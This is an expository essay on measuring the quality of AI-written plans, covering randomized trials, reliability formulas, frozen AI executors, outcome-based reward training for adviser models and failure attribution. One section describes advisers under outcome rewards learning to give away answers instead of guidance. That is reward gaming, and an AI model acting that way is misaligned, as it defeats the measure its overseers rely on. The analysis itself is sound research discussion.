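If the records show which crews were strong, the grader can compare strong crews with strong crews and weak with weak, and plan A comes out 6 ahead in both comparisons. But this only accounts for recorded differences, and head office may have chosen plans based on an unrecorded feeling about the manager. If the developer assigns plans at random, the plan is unrelated to crew strength and everything else about the shop, whether or not anyone recorded it.

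Random assignment is harder with plans than with pills because a planning service usually writes each plan for a particular client, and a bakery can't use a bookshop's plan. The developer can instead have the service write two plans for each shop and toss a coin to choose one. Whatever the service knew about the shop went into both plans, and only the coin determines which one the shop gets.

Assigning plans at random conflicts with Drexler's proposal that the service offer several plans and let the client choose. But if owners choose, ambitious owners will tend to pick ambitious plans, and the results will partly reflect the owners' ambition. One compromise is to let owners reject any plan they wouldn't accept and then choose randomly among the rest. The developer can then compare any two plans among owners who would accept either. This leaves out owners who rejected one of the two, but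 respects their choice.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair only if the grader counts every shop in the group it was assigned to, including shops that dropped the plan or closed without sending in their accounts. If the grader leaves out failing shops that stop reporting, the plan that causes more failures may look better.

Shops can also affect each other. If a relaunched shop draws its new customers from a competitor across the street that is testing the other plan, the grader counts the same customers twice, once as a gain for one plan and once as a loss for the other. Assigning all the shops in a town to the same plan avoids most of this but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

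### Many crews for each plan

A fair coin removes the bias but leaves the scatter, and how quickly the scatter averages out depends on who does the repeating. *Reliability* here means the share of the variation in plans' average results that comes from real differences between the plans. If crews and shocks are independent of the plans and of each other, it is:

**reliability = plan variance / (plan variance + crew variance ÷ number of crews + shock variance ÷ number of runs)**

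Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the shop example, one plan lies 3 above the mean and the other 3 below, so the plan variance is 9. Crews add or subtract 15, for a variance of 225, and demand adds or subtracts 20, for a variance of 400.

| How each plan is tested | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 9 / (9 + 225 + 400) | 1.4% |
| 25 runs by one crew | 9 / (9 + 225 + 16) | 3.6% |
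| One run by each of 25 crews | 9 / (9 + 9 + 16) | 26% |
| One run by each of 100 crews | 9 / (9 + 2.25 + 4) | 59% |

Twenty-five runs by one crew cost as much as 25 runs by different crews but measure the plan far less reliably, because the same crew affects every result. Even an unlimited number of runs by one crew would raise the reliability to only 9/234, or 3.8%. Testing a plan with many crews also helps when some plans suit some crews better than others, as the Kenyan experiment suggests they can.

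The formula assumes that each run has its own luck. If all 25 shops relaunch in the same year and demand is equally bad for all of them, averaging their results does not reduce the 400, and the reliability drops to 2.2%. This is most harmful when someone compares plans from different years. If both plans are carried out in the same year, shared bad luck lowers both averages equally, so the gap between them does not change. The grader may also be able to measure some of the luck and subtract it.

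A developer can compare two plans more precisely with the same number of runs by using crossed assignment, in which each crew carries out both plans, in different shops and in random order. The crew's strength cancels when the grader subtracts one result from the other. If the grader wants the gap of 6 to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, they need 278 runs with separate crews (139 of each plan) but 178 runs with crossed assignment (89 crews).

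The saving depends on crews not changing between the two plans. A crew that has just carried out plan A may apply some of what it learned to plan B. Randomizing the order balances this effect only if crews learn as much from plan B as from plan A. If they learn more from A, some of the benefit of that learning will be credited to B, and the gap between the plans will look too small.

How many crews a plan needs also depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer deciding whether to send one plan to a whole chain needs many crews to carry it out, but one comparing two versions of the planning service doesn't need to repeat any plan. If 200 shops are available, it is better for each version to write 100 different plans than to write four and try each one 25 times, because using more plans also averages out the luck of which plans the service wrote. But with only one trial per plan,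 the developer learns almost nothing about any single plan.

### From assignment to following

Random assignment measures as-assigned quality. An owner determined to carry out a plan may want to know what it does for people who follow it. Random assignment can help estimate that too, without comparing followers with non-followers.

Suppose a developer randomly gives a relaunch plan to half of a large group of shops and nothing to the rest. The shops with the plan earn 3 more on average, and 60% of them followed it. If the plan did nothing for the other 40%, the whole gain came from the followers:

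**3 = 0.6 × gain per follower + 0.4 × 0**

So the gain per follower is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5. *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (Bloom, 1984) deals with the same problem in social programmes, where some people assigned to a programme never turn up. Economists call the random assignment an instrument, meaning that it affects the result only by changing whether people follow the plan.

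The estimate avoids the mistake that is easy to make with the clofibrate figures, because the grader assumes only that the group with the plan resembled the group without it before the coin toss, not that followers resemble non-followers. If some comparison shops get the plan and follow it, the grader divides by the difference between the two groups' rates of following. If 10% of the comparison shops followed it, the estimate would be 3 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 6. This version also assumes that no shop would follow the plan if it wasn't given it but ignore it if it was. The 6 then describes the shops that followed the plan because they received it, not those that would have followed it anyway.

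Errors in the fidelity record distort the estimated gain per follower. If crews report that 75% of them followed the plan when the true figure is 60%, the estimated gain per follower is 4 instead of 5. Even with honest reports, the following rate is only an estimate from a sample, and Peck, Litwok and Keele (2017) point out that the usual calculation ignores the error in that estimate. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the noise, so a gain of 3 give or take 3 becomes 5 give or take 5.

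The method also requires the grader to classify each shop as having followed the plan or not. Suppose the grader counts only complete followers, but the other 40% did half the steps and gained from them. The calculation then attributes their gains to the complete followers. If doing half the steps gave half the benefit, the gain per complete follower would be 3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 3.75, and the estimate of 5 would be too high.

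The assumption most likely to fail with plans is that the document affects results only through its steps. Suppose an encouraging relaunch plan makes every crew that receives it work harder, and the extra effort alone raises results by 2. Then only 1 of the 3 came from following the steps, and the true gain per follower from the steps is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, so the estimate of 5 is three times the true gain. If the encouragement raised results by 4.2, the steps would be lowering each follower's result by 2, and the grader would still report a gain of 5.

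Medical researchers face a similar problem when they can randomize only the encouragement to take a treatment. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) analyses a trial that randomized who was encouraged to get a flu vaccination. People could get vaccinated or not, whether or not they were encouraged. A developer who tests plans always faces this problem, because they can randomize who receives a plan but not who carries out its steps. The encouragement or plan might also affect results by prompting other actions, as when a letter about flu leads someone to wash their hands more often or a relaunch plan leads a crew to clean the shop.

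In a drug trial, the placebo controls for much of this because both groups get pills and attention. The nearest equivalent for plans is to give the comparison group a different document that is just as encouraging. The Kenyan researchers did something similar by giving their comparison group a standard business guide, although a printed guide may motivate people less than an assistant that answers their questions. A developer can also look for shops that receive the plan but cannot follow it, perhaps because the plan is all about the shop window and the landlord forbids any change to it. If those shops also do better than similar shops without the plan, something other than the plan's steps is responsible. Finding no gain would be reassuring, though staff who know they can't use a plan may not be very motivated by it.

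The method also doesn't compare two plans' steps fairly. If only strong crews finish plan A while every crew finishes plan B, the two gains per follower are still measured on different groups of crews.

### Forty-three researchers and other people's ideas

The most thorough test of AI-written plans carried out by people comes from AI research. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each turn someone else's research idea into a finished project. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who saw only proposals had judged the AI ideas more novel than the human ones. The new study examined how the ideas fared once people carried them out.

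Si and colleagues let the executors choose topics they were comfortable with, such as factuality or coding, and then gave each of them a random idea from those topics. This kept people from picking the ideas that looked best while still matching them to their expertise. Neither the executors nor the later reviewers knew whether an idea came from a person or an AI. Each executor had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They worked an average of 103 hours, with 112.6 for human ideas and 93.7 for AI ideas. Afterward, 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project.

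| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work began, and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points, while the human ideas' scores held steady on everything except the overall score. The AI ideas' scores fell by significantly more, in the statistical sense, on every measure.

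After execution, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but none of the differences is significant if each project counts once. Counting projects is the better method because reviews of one project share the same idea, executor and luck. So the study gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but only weak evidence that they fell behind.

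Si and colleagues also kept a record that a grader of plans needs, by requiring executors to write down every change they wanted to make. The researchers allowed changes to the experiments but not to the central method. Executors made an average of 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas, mostly to details, such as using a newer model or a different dataset. One AI proposal called for a dataset that didn't exist. Reviewers compared each paper with an outline of the original idea and rated faithfulness almost equally, at 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas. They gave both groups the same average score for code quality.

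The executors made one type of change only to AI ideas. Six of these ideas proposed having people, such as native speakers of several languages, judge the results, and the executors used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had praised the use of native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. These changes could have weakened good plans, but when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell about as much as those of the full set. The substitutions also look at least partly like a planning fault, since the AI had been asked for ideas that someone could carry out in three months.

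*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the study as ruling out changes by the executors and attributing the gap to the ideas and the judges. That seems right for the changes the executors recorded. As for the judges, reviewers of a proposal often assume the method will work, while reviewers of a finished paper can see whether it did. Reviewers of the paper also notice weak comparisons and high computing costs, which hardly anyone mentions at the proposal stage. But this stricter standard applied to both groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more.

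The way the AI system chose its ideas probably contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the system started with 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Picking the most promising-looking proposals from such a large pool tends to favour those that look better than they are. Training a planner on a supervisor's advance judgment of plans, as Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought would prefer to do, would probably have some of the same effect.

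The early scores hardly predicted the later ones for individual ideas. For AI ideas the correlation was −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement, and for human ideas it was 0.16 and 0.21. These low correlations may be partly due to noise rather than poor advance judgment. Each idea had only one executor, so its later score also reflects that person's skill and luck, and even a perfect forecast of the idea's quality might have correlated poorly with it.

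Randomly assigning ideas to the study's 43 executors separates the source of an idea, human or AI, from the choices of the people who carry it out, but it doesn't separate any single idea from its executor. If an AI idea scored 2.3, nobody can tell from that score whether the idea was poor, the executor was having a bad few months, or the experiments came out badly by chance. With so few people, even the two groups could be somewhat unbalanced. The executors of AI ideas reported slightly more familiarity with their topics than the executors of human ideas, 3.4 out of 5 compared with 2.9, but spent about 19 fewer hours on the work.

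The grader should correct for those 19 hours if the AI ideas happened to go to busier people, but not if the ideas were less engaging or quicker to carry out, because the shorter time spent is then part of the ideas' effect.

Dropouts leave another gap in the results. Si and colleagues recruited 66 executors, and 23 of them did not finish. One of the 23 had an idea too vague to carry out without inventing the method, so the researchers ended the project and excluded it from the results. A measure of as-assigned quality should include that idea, with a low score. The other 22 left for personal reasons, but people may be more likely to leave for such reasons when they dislike the idea they were given.

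The ideas also covered only new ways of prompting language models, which researchers can test in weeks on modest budgets, and the AI system used a model that is now old. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how current planners would do, particularly in other fields.

Si and colleagues suggest using the results of such projects as rewards for training systems that generate ideas. They paid executors $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, or about $2,660 for an average project. At that rate, giving one idea to 25 executors would cost about $66,500, excluding reviews, and a training run needs grades for many ideas. AI executors are appealing largely because they can carry out the same plan repeatedly for far less.

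## Testing plans on a fixed AI executor

An AI model can carry out the same plan hundreds of times. If developers freeze the model by no longer updating its parameters, the same executor carries out every plan. Unlike a human crew, a frozen model can also start each run with no memory of the last. In some tasks, developers can also reset everything so that every plan starts from the same situation.

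In the shop example, two plans that met the same crew strength and the same demand always came out in the right order, 6 apart. A frozen executor gets close to that. The remaining noise comes from the executor's environment and from the executor itself, since a language model normally picks each word partly by chance. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, removes the executor's own randomness by making it always take its most likely action. But a plan might succeed in that one run only because of some small detail, and repeating the run would not reveal this.

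The developer can instead let the executor vary and average over many runs. If a plan's true success rate is q, its observed success rate over N runs has variance q(1 − q)/N. Suppose one plan works 60% of the time and another 50%. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the developer needs 196 runs of each plan. Running each plan that many times would be infeasible with human crews, but it is practical for many AI tasks.

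### Rewarding advice by what happens next

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, present a method called Caddie, which trains a small adviser model to help an AI agent partway through a task. A round of training has four steps:

1. The frozen agent starts the task and works until a randomly chosen point.
2. The adviser reads the record so far and writes G different pieces of advice.
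3. For each piece of advice, the agent continues from that point N times, until the task ends.
4. Each piece of advice earns the average final result of its continuations.

**reward for a piece of advice = (sum of the final results of its N continuations) / N**

Training then makes the adviser more likely to write the kind of advice that did better than the rest of its group. The agent doesn't change. All G pieces of advice follow the same earlier actions by the agent, so any luck before the chosen point cancels out of the comparison.

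In the main experiments G was 16 and N was 1, so the grade for each piece of advice was a single success or failure. That grade is a very poor measure of any one piece, but training needs only a reward that is higher on average for better advice, and the errors average out over many tasks. With N = 5, performance fluctuated less late in training but ended up about the same, so Polezhaev and colleagues kept N = 1, which required less compute.

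Caddie was tested on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several pieces of evidence, and on ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores. The agent and the adviser both started as copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Kimi K3, a much larger model, was instructed to give advice but not trained to do so.

| Success rate of the same agent | No adviser | Untrained Qwen3-4B adviser | Kimi K3 adviser | Caddie |
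|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, passages supplied | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| MuSiQue, searching Wikipedia | 10.4% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| ALFWorld | 23.8% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 49.7% |

Training the agent directly on the supplied-passage questions raised its success to 49.7%, slightly more than Caddie achieved with the untrained agent. After this training had stopped helping, a new adviser trained with the improved agent raised the figure to 63.6%.

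The method requires returning to the chosen point. This is easy if the agent is searching a fixed set of documents. It is harder if the agent has changed files, started programs or contacted outside services, and impossible if the agent is running a real shop.

### Paying for uplift

Caddie's reward does not account for whether the agent would have succeeded without advice. *Correct Is Not Enough* tests for this in its method, TraceLift. A planner writes out its reasoning about a maths or coding problem, a frozen executor uses it to write the answer, and an automatic checker marks the answer right or wrong. The executor also attempts the problem three times with the plan and three times without it. The difference between the two success rates is the plan's uplift. A separate model scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1 without seeing the executor's answer.

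**reward = ½ × success + ½ × quality × uplift**

Suppose a plan has a quality score of 0.8 and the executor's answer is right. If the executor succeeds in all three test runs with the plan but only one without it, the uplift is ⅔ and the reward is about 0.77. If it succeeds in all three runs both with and without the plan, the uplift is zero and the reward is 0.5. If the plan lowers the executor's successes from three to one, the reward is about 0.23. A worse-written plan that did equal harm would get a higher reward, because the quality score multiplies harm as well as benefit.

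On coding tests, a planner built on the model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.5% before training, 52.3% after training on success alone and 54.9% after training with TraceLift. For planners built on two other models, TraceLift beat training on success alone by 2.0 and 2.4 percentage points. On maths tests, the gain ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points. TraceLift's plans averaged 136 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 166 for training on success alone, so longer plans do not explain the gain.

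Removing uplift from the formula meant that the planner earned half its reward for quality alone. This lowered the coding average to 51.6%, below the result of training on success alone. Reasoning that looks good evidently doesn't always help the executor. Keeping quality × uplift but dropping the success term gave 52.7%. A planner can earn that reward by slightly improving an attempt that is still very likely to fail.

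It is less clear how much of the gain comes from comparing the executor with and without a plan. All plans for the same problem share the same no-plan success rate, so subtracting it doesn't change which plan has the highest success rate, but it does determine whether quality adds to the reward or reduces it. TraceLift also runs the executor more often for each plan, and some of the gain may come from measuring success more accurately. The evidence for this is mixed. The coding average was 53.8% when the executor ran once with the plan and once without, 54.9% with three runs of each, and 53.2% with five. *Correct Is Not Enough* suggests that too much averaging blurs differences that training can use, but chance variation between training runs seems at least as likely an explanation.

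### Crediting two planning stages separately

A plan often contains several decisions, and a developer who can rerun it can also work out which of them helped. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train a planner that splits a task into subtasks and then chooses how a pool of AI workers should handle each one, such as by having one worker do it alone or several debate it. When the task fails, a developer cannot tell from the final result alone whether the split or the way the workers were used was at fault.

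Wu and Lu use nested runs. The planner writes several splits of the same task, and for each split it writes several teamwork plans. The workers carry out all of them. Leaving costs aside, the credits are:

- **credit for a teamwork plan** = its result − the average result of the teamwork plans for the same split
- **credit for a split** = the average result of its teamwork plans − the average over all splits

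For example, a planner might produce two splits with two teamwork plans each. Split 1 succeeds with one teamwork plan and fails with the other, and split 2 fails with both. Split 1 averages 0.5 and split 2 averages 0, so the overall average is 0.25. Relative to that average, split 1 gets a reward of +0.25 and split 2 gets −0.25. Relative to split 1's average, its successful teamwork plan gets +0.5 and its failed one gets −0.5. If the planner instead received one reward for each whole run, split 1 would get −0.25 every time poor teamwork made the run fail, even though it was the better split.

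Adding separate credit raised average success over eight benchmarks from 49.6% to 51.9%. A planner that made both decisions at once and learned from the shared result scored 48.5%. The full method also gives teamwork plans a lower reward when they use more workers. This reduced the average number of worker calls from 7.8 to 5.4 and lowered average success by only 0.4 points.

The credit for a split resembles as-assigned quality in that it depends on the teamwork plans the planner currently writes. A split that needs clever teamwork will get little credit until the planner writes better teamwork plans, and by then training may have made the planner less likely to choose that split.

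### Advice written with hindsight

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, uses repeated runs to produce training examples for an adviser model. The frozen executor attempts each training task under several strategies, including one that adds nothing to its usual instructions. A teacher model receives the grades and records of these runs and writes the advice that would have helped most. A small adviser model then learns to write that advice from the task alone. When adding nothing ties with other strategies, the training label is to add nothing, so that the adviser does not learn to give unnecessary advice.

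Koyluoglu measures the benefit as the average improvement on new tasks. The advice raised a research agent's score on FrontierFinance, a set of financial research questions, from 52.9% to 56.6%. That agent already led the public ranking. Its own high-effort setting scored 56.0% and cost more. In a simulated online shop, the advice raised a much weaker executor's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2%.

Choosing the best strategy after the fact partly selects for luck. If several equally good strategies each get one run, one may come out ahead by chance. Running the winner again on the same task takes little compute and helps check whether it was lucky.

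### When the executor drops the plan

A fixed executor may still depart from the plan it is given. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose a type of plan and write one, then gave the plan to a general-purpose executor that decides what to do one step at a time. On three of their four benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs completed the plan's steps in order. In ALFWorld, this share was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps, 5% to 21% for six or seven, and close to zero for longer ones.

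They then built executors whose own program follows the structure of the plan. One of them handles a hierarchical plan by passing each subgoal to a separate worker. Another carries out several candidate plans and keeps the result that a judge model prefers, which Oota and colleagues call search. For one model, DeepSeek-V4, the ALFWorld results were:

| How DeepSeek-V4 carried out the task | Success rate |
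|---|---|
| No explicit plan | 0.44 |
| Plan given to the general-purpose executor | 0.48 |
| Executor matched to the type of plan the model chose | 0.72 |
| Hierarchical executor for every task | 0.84 |
| Search executor for every task | 0.92 |

The rise from 0.48 to 0.92 overstates the effect of following a plan more faithfully. The search executor gets several attempts at each task, and the hierarchical executor reached 0.96 when given three retries. The plans also changed with the executor. The fairest comparison is probably between 0.48 and 0.72, because in both cases the model chose the type of plan. That is still a large improvement, but it did not appear on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, where the matched executor scored 0.46 and the general-purpose one 0.47.

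A developer who ran DeepSeek-V4's plans only on the general-purpose executor would have concluded that planning barely helps in ALFWorld. Having a judge model rate the plans would not have corrected this, because its ratings barely correlated with success on individual tasks (at most 0.18). Most ratings were near the top of a three-point scale, which left little room for a stronger correlation.

Even with a complete log, it can be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. When two human annotators judged this for Oota and colleagues, their agreement with each other was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic check agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

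### Blaming the planner or the executor

Several groups have built AI systems that read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible. These systems usually look for the *decisive error*, which *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Their system, CHIEF, has an explicit rule for runs that get stuck in a loop. It attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the executor if the planner tries sensible changes but the executor keeps failing. Other cases are harder to assign. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the task requires something within a five-minute walk, and it is unclear whether the planner failed to pass on the condition properly or the browsing agent ignored it. If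 correcting either step would have made the run succeed, the definition attributes the failure to the planner because the plan came first.

Most tests use Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs labelled by human experts. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions and compared them with their own, which picks out the steps linked to the final answer. They also used a newer collection of much longer runs. The ranges below cover two underlying models.

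| Method and type of log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, short logs, Wang and colleagues' own test | 77% | 52% |
| CHIEF, short logs, rerun by Luo and colleagues | 60–64% | 37–41% |
| CHIEF, long logs, Wang and colleagues' own test | 78% | 29% |
| CHIEF, long logs, rerun by Luo and colleagues | 55–57% | 10–14% |
| CoLFA, short logs | 66–68% | 52–55% |
| CoLFA, long logs | 62% | 28–29% |
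| CoLFA, very long logs (156 steps on average) | 52% | 22–24% |

CHIEF may have scored lower in the rerun partly because the underlying model changed. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that accuracy tends to fall as logs get longer, which is a problem for grading long plans.

Stronger models are better at finding errors, but they improve more at naming the agent responsible than the step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to find the error. On the longer Who&When logs, it named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. The percentages suggest a test set of only 28 logs. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. One small model named the right step in at most 14% of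 short logs, while a classifier trained on its activity found it in 48%. Some of the errors may therefore occur because information in the model's activity doesn't reach its answer, which might be easier to fix than a lack of understanding.

These error rates would distort a grade. Suppose executor mistakes ruin 20% of runs under either plan, while planning mistakes ruin 20% of plan A's runs and 40% of plan B's. A judge that assigns blame correctly 70% of the time would blame the planner in 20% of A's runs and 34% of B's, shrinking the measured gap between the plans from 20 percentage points to 14. If the judge also tends to blame planners when plans are long, it will grade long plans unfairly low.

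With a frozen executor, a developer can test more directly by correcting the suspected step, rerunning the rest several times and seeing whether it succeeds. Luo and colleagues say they have yet to check their own method this way. A developer who only wants to know which of two plans works better with that executor can compare their average results without assigning blame.

### Advice that suits one executor

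A plan that works well with one frozen executor may work badly with another. Polezhaev and colleagues tested their MuSiQue advisers with three larger agents not used in training. With the passages supplied, advice raised those agents' success by 9 to 13 points, compared with 25 for the agent used in training. When the agents searched Wikipedia instead, the gains ranged from less than 1 point to about 6.

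The results were more uneven on new kinds of task. On DeepDive, which requires searching the web for obscure facts, the adviser trained on supplied passages lowered one larger agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. That drop is only a little larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. With the adviser trained on Wikipedia searches, the same agent scored 49.8%. Both advisers raised this agent's success rate on customer-service tasks, by about 8 points for retail and 1 to 4 points for airlines.

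The clearest sign that advisers become tuned to one executor comes from the agent that Polezhaev and colleagues first trained on the supplied passages. An adviser trained with that improved agent raised its score by 13.9 points, while the adviser trained with the original version of the same model raised it by 2.0. The difference disappeared on Wikipedia searches, where the adviser trained with the original version added 4.8 points and the other added 3.7.

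Executors have different weaknesses. On DeepDive, the small agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from advice about what to search for. A larger agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most from being told to answer. Tailoring advice to an agent's weaknesses, or executor fitting, is useful. But a developer who tests on only one agent may conclude that advice is good in general when it only corrects that agent's weaknesses.

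As with human crews, more runs with the same executor don't help with this. Suppose plan A beats plan B by 6 on average across all executors, but the gap varies between executors with a standard deviation of 10. If the variation follows a bell curve, a grader who tests on one randomly chosen executor will pick the wrong plan about 27% of the time, even with unlimited runs. Testing on nine executors reduces that to about 4%. The nine need to differ in relevant ways, and nine versions of the same model may not.

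Wu and Lu address part of the problem by keeping workers' identities out of planning. Their planner receives only a summary of how well the workers suit each subtask, and a separate component assigns the work. With four new workers, the system averaged 50.2%, compared with 47.5% when all the workers did each task independently. Conductor, an earlier system that learns which worker to use as part of its planning, fell from 44.0% with the original workers to 40.9% with the new ones.

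### When the adviser solves the task itself

If a task needs no outside information, an adviser can earn the highest reward by working out the answer and telling the executor to copy it. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this when they trained Caddie on mathematical reasoning. After a few hundred steps, the adviser increasingly supplied solutions that the executor could follow directly.

This is unsurprising given the reward formula. Suppose a useful hint lets the agent solve a problem 70% of the time. If the adviser instead gives a correct solution and the agent always copies it, the agent succeeds 100% of the time, so no hint can score higher. The reward then measures how well the adviser solves problems and is a poor measure of how well it guides anyone.

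This is harder, but still possible, in tasks that require searching or acting. Polezhaev and colleagues instructed their MuSiQue adviser not to answer the question. But in two of the DeepDive runs they reproduce, the adviser told the agent exactly what title to give as its final answer. The advice was reasonable because the agent had already found the evidence in both cases, but it still gave away the answer. TraceLift's quality score for coding partly guards against this by penalizing reasoning that simply provides the finished program.

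An AI that writes a plan for a crew to rearrange a shop window cannot move anything itself. The closest it can come to doing so is to write a script that specifies every movement and leaves the crew nothing to decide. Such a plan could do very well with an obedient AI executor and much worse with a crew that knows things the planner doesn't.

### From AI executors to people

Cheap tests on AI executors would be most valuable if they predicted what happens when people carry out the same plans. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues is a reason for caution, because its conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures seen with real people. But that result concerns people describing symptoms and interpreting advice, not months of work on a project.

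A frozen model also lacks much of what makes human execution vary, such as losing motivation after a few months or resenting a humiliating instruction. A developer can tell it to act like a tired shop assistant, but then the result depends on what the model has learned about how tired shop assistants behave.

AI executors are probably better at finding faults in a plan's steps than at predicting which plan people will abandon halfway. An AI executor would probably have noticed the non-existent dataset in Si and colleagues' study before anyone started work on the idea.

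A developer can test the prediction by giving the same plans to AI executors and to randomly assigned people, then comparing the gaps between the plans' results in the two groups. If the gaps are similar, AI runs can replace some of the human runs. The developer would have to repeat the comparison as training continues, because a planner that learns from AI executors will gradually write plans unlike the ones in the original test.

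## Removing chance and outside shocks from a result

When people carry out a plan, the developer cannot rerun it under the same conditions, as they could with a frozen AI executor. But they can often find out what outside conditions were like that year and subtract their effect from the result. Done properly, this adjustment lets the grader detect the difference between plans with fewer runs, without changing which plan is better on average.

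The average of n runs has a variance equal to the noise variance divided by n, and the gap between two such averages has twice that. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the grader therefore needs:

**runs of each plan = 8 × noise variance / gap²**

In the shop example the gap is 6, crews contribute 225 to the noise variance and demand contributes 400.

| What the grader has removed | Noise variance left | Runs of each plan |
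|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 625 | 139 |
| Crew differences | 400 | 89 |
| Half of demand's effect on each result | 325 | 73 |
| All of demand's effect | 225 | 50 |

Even a rough correction helps. If the grader can halve demand's effect, from 20 to 10 in either direction, the variance from demand falls by three quarters. Corrections save the most runs when the gap between plans is small. With a gap of 3, the grader would need 556 runs of each plan without any correction and 200 with demand's effect removed.

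### Comparing shops that had the same year

Economists have studied this problem in managers' pay. If a manager's pay depends on the company's share price, the manager earns more whenever the whole industry booms. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the work behind that year's economics prize, says it is better to filter out such luck by comparing the company with others in its industry. In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmstrom had proved a more general result, that pay should depend on any signal that adds information about what the manager did. A signal unrelated to both the manager's actions and luck is useless for this purpose, but demand or rivals' share prices can be useful even if the manager has no influence over them, because they help show how much of the result was luck.

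Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, applied this to schemes that judge people against their peers. He found that such comparisons are useful only for the information they provide, and that "Competition per se is worthless." A grader therefore gains nothing by ranking plans against each other unless the shops that used them were affected by some of the same chance events. Subtracting the result of a shop in another region and another year from a plan's result only adds that shop's luck to the grade.

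Noise makes pay contracts more expensive because managers want extra pay for taking on risk. A planning service needs no such premium, but noise means more runs are needed to grade its plans. The statistical argument for removing noise is the same in both cases, yet many firms ignore it. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that chief executives' bonuses often take no account of how the rest of the industry did, although nearly every oil company makes money when oil prices rise. One explanation it cites is that many of these firms are poorly governed. A developer that wants its planning service to look good has a similar motive to report raw profits after a good year.

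The simplest way to compare plans A and B for the shops is to test both in the same towns in the same year. Demand then cancels out, and 50 pairs of shops are enough. If each town tests only one plan, the grader can subtract the average result of local shops that carried on as before. The grader should use several of these shops, because luck with their own crews also affects their results. With one comparison shop per run, the noise variance is 450 and the grader needs 100 runs of each plan. With nine, the variance is 250 and the grader needs 56 runs of each.

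This works only if the comparison shops had the same luck. Suppose they are in another town, and demand there has a correlation of 0.5 with demand in the test town. The variance of the difference in demand is still 400, so the subtraction removes no noise. With a correlation below 0.5, it adds noise. The plan also must not affect the comparison shops, which rules out direct competitors of the relaunched shop.

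Poker researchers have tried a similar comparison. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes matches in which two people play a computer in separate rooms with the same cards but the sides swapped, so a lucky deal helps the computer in one room and hurts it in the other. Four professionals played a program called Claudico this way. After 80,000 hands over seven days, Claudico had clearly lost, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Schmid calls the method's benefit modest. One likely reason is that the same cards no longer bring the same luck once the betting differs between the two tables.

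### Subtracting luck that someone has measured

The grader doesn't have to subtract a comparison in full. A control variate is a correction with an average of zero that cancels known luck. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard formula, which in the terms used here is:

**corrected result = result − c × (measured luck − its average)**

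If the plan has no influence on the measured luck, the plan's average result stays the same for any fixed c. The best c is the covariance of the result and the measured luck, divided by the variance of the measured luck. It leaves this much noise:

**noise left = (1 − correlation²) × original noise**

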